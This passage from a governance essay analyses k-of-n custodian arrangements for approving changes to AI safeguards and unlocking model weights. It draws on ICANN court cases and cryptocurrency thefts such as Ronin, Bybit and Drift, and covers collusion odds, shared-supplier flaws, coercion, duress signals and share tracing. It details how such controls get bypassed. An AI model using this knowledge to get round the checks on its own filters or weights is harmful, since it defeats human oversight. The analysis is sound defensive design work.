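A district court cancelled the writs in November 2014, holding that country domains were not property that creditors could attach under District of Columbia law. The appeal court reached the same result in August 2016 for a different reason. It assumed, without deciding, that the domains were property and that the governments had some interest in them. It then relied on a federal statute that lets a court protect people who are not liable for the debt, and found that any transfer would harm ICANN and others.

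Henderson's explanation depends on what an American court could not control. If someone looked up example.ir after the transfer, the root would send the query to the creditors' new server, but the records of who owned each Iranian name would still be on servers abroad. The existing managers would not hand those records over, according to ICANN, and the court was "powerless" to make them. The new server could not find example.ir, although the site itself would still be running.

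Network operators abroad could also stop using ICANN's root. Iran could require its internet providers to send .ir queries to the old server, and other countries might do the same. The same address could then lead to different websites in different places, known as a split root. The US government, which supported ICANN in the case, warned that the global internet community might "turn their backs on ICANN for good".

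*Weinstein* did not establish that ICANN is beyond the reach of American courts. The court did not decide whether a country domain is property, and the creditors had forfeited several arguments by not raising them properly. The US government also opposed the creditors, and a judge might weigh the same harms differently if the government itself asked for the change and said national security required it. At the time, the Commerce Department had to authorise changes to the management of country domains, but it gave up that role two months after the decision.

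The independence of the registry managers and network operators abroad mattered to the outcome, because they ran their own equipment and could stop relying on ICANN's. The volunteers played no part in it.

### Ukraine's request

On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion began, Ukraine's minister for digital transformation asked ICANN to revoke the .ru, .su and .рф domains (Fedorov, 2022). He also asked ICANN to help revoke security certificates for websites in those domains and to shut down root servers in Moscow and St Petersburg. He planned to ask RIPE NCC, the registry that distributes internet addresses in the region, to withdraw its Russian members' right to use their addresses in a separate request.

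ICANN's chief executive, Göran Marby, refused within days. In his reply, quoted in Neylon (2022), *ICANN Refuses Ukrainian Request to Pull Russian Internet Domains*, he wrote that ICANN's policies did not let it disconnect country domains unilaterally. ICANN normally acts on these domains at the request of authorised parties in the country concerned. Independent operators maintained the root servers, and other companies issued the certificates. Marby said ICANN would stay neutral "regardless of the provocations". *ICANN responds to Ukraine’s request to cut Russia off from the domain*, from Digital Watch, adds that he said the organisation had no authority to impose sanctions.

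The refusal is evidence that ICANN will keep to a policy of neutrality under strong moral and political pressure, but much weaker evidence of what it would do under legal compulsion. Fedorov's letter was not a court order, so ICANN could refuse without risking contempt. An American sanctions order making the same demands could have exposed ICANN and its staff to penalties, and Marby could not have answered it by pointing to ICANN's policies.

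### Custodians in nine countries and a developer in one

An AI developer could recruit nine custodians from nine countries within months, but it could not relocate as easily. Its headquarters, its directors and most of its engineers may be in one country, along with many of the data centres that run its models. That country's government can ignore the custodians and order the developer to remove the check.

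The developer's own government can also stop changes without a blocking set. It could forbid the developer from installing an update that all nine custodians had signed, or order the data centres to shut down. The limit of n − k custodians per country therefore protects against obstruction by other governments, but not by the developer's own.

Data centres abroad would reduce this concentration only slightly. If the parent company can control them from its headquarters, a court in that country can order it to change what they run. Each host government could also seize the machines or cut off their electricity. Most customers of an AI service lack the control that resolver operators have in the DNS. They can switch to a competitor, but they cannot keep running the old version without its weights.

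Placing custodians in different countries is much more useful if encrypted weights and enclaves prevent the developer from running an unapproved version, because its government would then need genuine signatures from the custodians. Suppose six of nine custodians must sign, and three live in the developer's country while two live in each of three other countries. The developer's government could compel the three residents but would still need three more signatures from at least two other countries. It could not use the CLOUD Act or the e-Evidence Regulation to obtain them, so it would have to rely on voluntary help from other governments or on its leverage over individual custodians.

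The developer's government may not accept that result. The US Defense Department objected to a veto by Anthropic, an American company, and would probably object more strongly to a veto by foreigners. The government could refuse to buy the model, or use export controls to stop foreign custodians from testing unreleased versions. Putting some custodians in the developer's country might make the arrangement easier to accept. With two of the nine there, a 6 of 9 rule would still require four signatures from abroad.

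## Threats, deception and collusion among custodians

A kidnapper or a foreign intelligence service can coerce a custodian without having jurisdiction over them, and some custodians may be willing to cheat for money. IANA puts the chance of finding a colluding group for the DNS root key at less than one in a million, assuming that 5% of the people in trusted roles are dishonest and that each person's honesty is independent of everyone else's.

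### The one-in-a-million estimate

The volunteers supply less of this protection than the staff do. Any three of a site's seven Crypto Officers can activate an HSM. If each has a 5% chance of being dishonest, the chance that exactly three are dishonest is

35 × 0.05³ × 0.95⁴ = 0.36%

where 35 is the number of ways to choose three people from seven. Adding the chances of four or more brings the total to 0.38%, or about one in 270. For the Recovery Key Share Holders, the chance that at least five of the seven are dishonest is about six in a million. Neither figure is below one in a million.

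The staff roles account for the difference. A ceremony needs a Ceremony Administrator, an Internal Witness and one person from each of two pairs of Safe Security Controllers. Suppose only one employee can act as administrator and only one as witness. The chance that both are dishonest, and that each pair of controllers includes someone dishonest, is 0.05² × 0.0975², or about one in 42,000. Multiplying this by the officers' one in 270 gives about one in 11 million. The risk rises with every extra employee who can act as administrator or witness, because plotters have more people to choose from. According to IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure*, the administrator also holds a guard key, which is needed along with an officer's own key to open a deposit box.

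But the staff share an employer. If one manager could get all four to cooperate, and had a 5% chance of being dishonest, the overall chance would be 5% of 0.38%, or about one in 5,300. A manager who invoked the disaster procedure would not need the officers.

### One event that reaches everyone

Now add a 1% chance of a single event that compromises every custodian at once, such as a flaw in a device they all use. The total risk is 1% plus 99% of the original risk:

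| Rule | Custodians fail independently | With a 1% chance of a shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 7 | 0.38% | 1.37% |
| 5 of 7 | 0.0006% | 1.0006% |
| 5 of 9 | 0.003% | 1.003% |
| 7 of 9 | 0.000003% | 1.000003% |

Raising the threshold from three to five of seven makes independent collusion more than 600 times less likely. But it lowers the total probability, which includes the shared event, only from 1.37% to 1.0006%, and no higher threshold can bring that total below 1%.

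Owners of Coldcard devices, which keep bitcoin keys offline, discovered a shared flaw of this kind in July 2026. A 2021 software change had made the devices generate keys partly or wholly from predictable values (Bitcoin Optech, 2026). Keys from the worst-affected models had about 40 bits of unpredictability instead of 128, leaving roughly a trillion possibilities, few enough for a thief to search without touching the device. By 3 August, thieves had taken nearly $116 million from more than 5,200 addresses (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Bitcoin owners rocked by $116 million hack*). Updating the device did not repair keys it had already made.

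People who divided control of their bitcoin among several keys were safer only if the keys came from different manufacturers. The custody company Unchained, quoted in scenarica's *Origin Unknown*, warned that customers with two Coldcard keys in a 2 of 3 arrangement were the most exposed. The limits on custodians per country can also apply to suppliers, so under a 5 of 9 rule, no more than four custodians should rely on the same maker's HSM. Using different brands doesn't help if they generate keys with the same code.

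### Keys that one company or one person could use

In four well-known cases, an attacker or a single event had to overcome much less than the formal arrangement suggested:

| Case | Independence on paper | Real point of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Ronin, a blockchain used for games (2022) | Any five of nine signers | One company's systems |
| Multichain, a service for moving assets between blockchains (2023) | Several operators signing jointly | One man's cloud account |
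| Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange (2025) | At least three signers | One supplier's website |
| Ledger, a maker of devices that store keys (2025) | Two founders, only one of them held captive | The other founder's concern for the captive |

On 23 March 2022, thieves forged two withdrawals from Ronin and took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million dollar-linked tokens. Withdrawals needed signatures from five of nine computers called validators. Sky Mavis, the company behind Ronin, ran four of them, one fewer than a withdrawal required. Ronin's *Back to Building* explains that the attackers deceived an employee, got into the company's systems and took control of all four.

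The fifth signature came from Axie DAO, a separate organisation that had let Sky Mavis sign on its behalf during a busy period in November 2021. The practice stopped in December, but nobody withdrew the permission, so Sky Mavis alone could still produce five signatures.

Sky Mavis had chosen a threshold of five because some validators were slow to keep up with the network, according to Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022). After the theft, it raised the threshold to eight. The higher threshold would have stopped these attackers, but it also let any two validators block every withdrawal. The company also planned to expand to 21 validators within three months, which would help only if different people controlled them.

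Multichain's operators each ran a server that took part in joint signing. On 21 May 2023, Chinese police detained the chief executive, known as Zhaojun. The team then learned that the operators had lost access to the servers, all of which ran under Zhaojun's personal cloud account, according to a statement quoted in Crowdfund Insider's *Multichain Halts Operations as CEO Zhaojun’s Sister Now Detained by Chinese Authorities* (2023). In practice, he alone could sign or prevent signing. The Block reports that the police also took his computers, phones, hardware wallets and recovery phrases.

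About $130 million left Multichain on 6–7 July and about $107 million on 9–10 July. Blockworks' *Multichain* attributes the first transfer to Zhaojun and his sister, but Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Multichain finally confirms their CEO was arrested in China* says the team blamed an unknown party. The team said Zhaojun's sister made the second transfer to try to preserve funds.

Practical tests might have revealed both problems, though a public list of signers would not have. Custodians could test for a problem like Multichain's by signing a harmless change while the operator's staff are locked out of every account. An outside tester with full access to the operator's systems could test for one like Ronin's by trying to produce a signing set without asking any custodian.

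### Three signers and one website

On 21 February 2025, thieves gained control of an offline wallet holding about $1.5 billion at the exchange Bybit, without needing to steal a key. At least three authorised signers approved what looked like a routine transfer from the wallet but was actually a change that gave the thieves control of it. Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* traces the theft to Safe{Wallet}, the company that supplied the approval website, where attackers had compromised a developer's computer and altered what the site showed to Bybit. The signers had separate keys but relied on the same source of information about what they were approving.

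A signer's hardware device can show the request on its own screen. According to CertiK, a blockchain security firm, Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, said that he was the last to sign and had not checked the data on his device. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, accept that a careful check could have prevented the theft. But they also show that a signer could easily have missed the difference, because the data was not human-readable and Bybit had approved a similar type of operation in January.

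### A threat to one person that moves another

In January 2025, kidnappers abducted Ledger's co-founder David Balland and his wife from their home in France and held them separately. They demanded a ransom in cryptocurrency from another Ledger co-founder and received part of it. Hogg (2025), in *French military police rescue co-founder of €1.3bn crypto startup Ledger*, reports that police rescued both captives and took ten people into custody, and the authorities recovered almost all of the ransom paid.

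As far as the public knows, the kidnappers were not trying to defeat a k of n rule. But the person who received the demand was free, and the threat to a colleague was still enough to obtain money. If custodians are friends, relatives or close colleagues, a threat to one may therefore be enough to make the others comply.

Fortune (2026) reports 72 documented physical attacks on cryptocurrency holders in 2025, 75% more than in 2024. CertiK's *2026 Wrench Attacks Overview* (2026) counted 34 in the first four months of 2026, 24 of them in France. The French interior ministry acknowledged 41 there, so the published counts are probably too low. More than half of CertiK's cases involved a member of the main target's family.

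Custodians of AI safeguards would probably attract fewer ordinary criminals than cryptocurrency holders do, because a signature on a filter setting cannot be spent as money. The people most likely to threaten them would be those who wanted an unrestricted model, and some might have the resources of a state. The figures on attacks against cryptocurrency holders are therefore a better guide to the methods attackers would use than to how often they would use them. Custodians' families also need protection, because an arrangement that covers only the custodians would leave many of the likely victims unprotected.

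### Keeping custodians' names secret

Kidnappers can't target a custodian they can't identify. CertiK describes attackers who choose victims from leaked data, including names, home addresses and financial details, so they don't need to follow anyone first. A French tax official is accused of looking up cryptocurrency holders in government software and selling the results to criminals.

Keeping the custodians' names secret would also make collusion harder if they did not know one another, but it would stop the public from checking whether they were independent. A developer could appoint nine friends, or one person under nine names, and outsiders would see only nine valid keys. Custodians who did not know one another could not compare legal demands or notice that they were all receiving the same false information. The names might leak anyway through salaries, tax records or travel bookings,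 and the developer might know them from the start.

A reasonable compromise is to publish the names of the organisations that hold keys and their financial ties to the developer, but to withhold the duty rota and the names and addresses of the employees who use the keys. An outside auditor could check those employees' identities and conflicts of interest. Withholding names protects staff at a large university better than staff at a six-person research group, where an attacker could guess who holds the key. The auditor's list would also be a target, so the auditor should keep it offline and tell the custodians immediately if it leaks.

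### Delays before a change takes effect

A theft in April 2026 showed how much damage can result when a small quorum can approve changes that take effect immediately. Drift, a cryptocurrency exchange, had a security council of five people, any two of whom could approve administrative changes. Crowell & Moring's *Drift Protocol Exploit* (2026) describes how North Korean actors posing as a trading firm began meeting Drift's staff in person in autumn 2025. They attended conferences, helped fix minor problems and deposited more than $1 million of their own money. They eventually persuaded two council members to sign transactions in advance without realising that these would transfer control of the exchange.

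Drift replaced four of its five council members around 27 March and removed the delay before changes took effect, according to Blockaid, a company that sells transaction checks. By 30 March, the attackers had the signatures they needed from the new council. They used the signatures on 1 April and took about $285 million within minutes.

Crowell & Moring, a law firm, recommends a delay of 24, 48 or 72 hours for important actions, as well as a majority threshold such as three of five. During the delay, the custodians who did not sign can examine the change and warn those who did. This works only if someone notices the pending change. Sky Mavis discovered the Ronin theft after six days, when a user could not make a withdrawal, so a 72-hour delay without an announcement would have ended before anyone noticed. The check should announce every pending change to all the custodians and to the public.

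The rules must also specify who can stop a pending change. If any custodian could cancel it, each would have a veto. A better rule would let signers withdraw their own signatures during the delay. If five of nine have signed and one realises that the request was misleading, withdrawing leaves four signatures and the change fails. This gives nobody a new veto, because that custodian could have refused to sign. Signatures should also expire after a few days and become invalid if the membership changes, so that an attacker cannot collect them over several months.

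A delay also makes kidnapping harder. Police freed Balland the day after his abduction. Kidnappers who had to wait 72 hours for a change to take effect would run a greater risk of being caught, although they might also hold the victim longer.

A delay slows repairs. Emergency fixes that need only two signatures, as in the earlier 5 of 9 arrangement, could skip the delay, but deceiving two people was also enough for Drift's attackers.

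### Duress signals

A custodian under threat could enter a second PIN that looks normal to the attacker but raises an alarm. If the HSM then produced a false signature, a competent attacker could detect it by testing it with the custodian's public key. The check could instead accept a second public key for each custodian and secretly count signatures that match it as refusals. But the developer's engineers could see which keys were which, and one of them might tell the attacker.

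The HSM therefore has to produce a genuine signature and send the alarm separately. The alarm helps only if there is a delay before the change takes effect, so that the other custodians could call the police and ask other signers to withdraw. These withdrawals should stay hidden until the delay ends, because the attacker might take revenge on the captive if they became public at once. An arrangement that announces everything else about a pending change would have to make an exception for them.

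Attackers who know a duress PIN exists can demand both PINs and threaten to punish any trick. A custodian may also be too frightened to use the duress PIN, especially if the kidnappers are holding a relative elsewhere, as they did in Balland's case. People who rarely enter a PIN also sometimes enter the wrong one. Duress signals are easy enough to include, but the arrangement should still be safe if nobody dares to use them.

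A simpler precaution is for another custodian to video call each signer during the delay and ask a few questions about why they approved the change. The call may reveal that a signer is under pressure. If a signer has been deceived, describing the change in their own words may also show that they misunderstood it.

### Independent displays of what is being signed

At Bybit, a separate screen helped little because it did not show the request in a form a person could easily understand. Rivas and colleagues argue that a simpler wallet, limited to the few operations Bybit needed, could have displayed readable requests. They also suggest an internal service that checks each transaction against fixed rules.

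For an AI filter, a custodian's device could show the old and new values in one line, such as "hacking filter limit: 0.5 to 0.7", beside the hash of the new list. The custodian would obtain the files directly and recompute the hash on another computer, using software not supplied by the developer. The device could show a short change to a system prompt in full, but for retrained weights it could show little more than a hash and a version number.

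Requests to change the rules should look very different from ordinary updates. The approvals that led to the Bybit and Drift thefts gave the attackers control, which they then used to take the money. A request to replace a custodian or lower the quorum could require a separate key that custodians keep elsewhere and use only for such changes.

Separate displays are expensive. Under a 5 of 9 rule, no review program should serve more than four custodians, so at least three different teams must each write and maintain one. Likewise, no more than four custodians should rely on any one evaluator's test results.

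### Refreshing shares and tracing leaks

Custodians can protect against slow theft by refreshing their shares, which replaces the shares without changing the key. Suppose a thief has a 1% chance each month of stealing any given share from a 5-of-9 arrangement. If the shares never change, the thief has about a 39% chance of collecting five within five years. If the custodians refresh them every month, the chance falls below one in a million, provided the thefts are independent and the custodians really destroy the old shares.

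Refreshing key shares would not have helped Bybit, whose signers willingly signed with valid keys, or Multichain, where every server ran under one person's account. Custodians who each hold a separate key have no shares to refresh, so they would have to replace their keys.

Traceable secret sharing is meant to deter custodians from selling their shares. A corrupt custodian might sell a program with a share hidden inside it, which recovers the key when the buyer adds enough other shares. Tracing identifies the seller from the program's outputs. Vipul Goyal, Yifan Song and Akshayaram Srinivasan introduced the technique in 2021, and Dan Boneh, Aditi Partap and Lior Rotem published a more efficient version based on Shamir's scheme in 2024.

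A small example uses a 2 of n rule and the formula 13 + 5x, again modulo 17. The custodian at x = 4 has the share 16 and hides it in a program for sale. An investigator buys the program and enters an invented share for x = 1. If the invented share is 0, the program returns 6. If it is 1, the program returns 13. The answer has risen by 7, which is the coefficient that the program applies to the investigator's share:

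4 / (4 − 1) = 7 (modulo 17)

Only a hidden share at x = 4 gives that coefficient, so the investigator has found the seller. In a real scheme, each custodian's x is a large random number that the other custodians do not know, so it is hard to frame someone else.

A careful seller could defeat this simple test by having the program check its answer against the public key, detect the invented shares and return no answer. Tracing also requires someone to find the program and buy it. Tracing cannot distinguish a custodian who sold a share from one who lost it to a thief, and it does nothing against a full signing set that uses its shares in private.

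Separate signatures already identify who signed a safeguard approval. Tracing leaked shares to their custodians would be more useful for the key that decrypts a model's weights, because custodians might sell shares of that key without leaving a signature. A hardware security module (HSM) that never reveals its share makes such a sale harder, unless the custodian sells the device.
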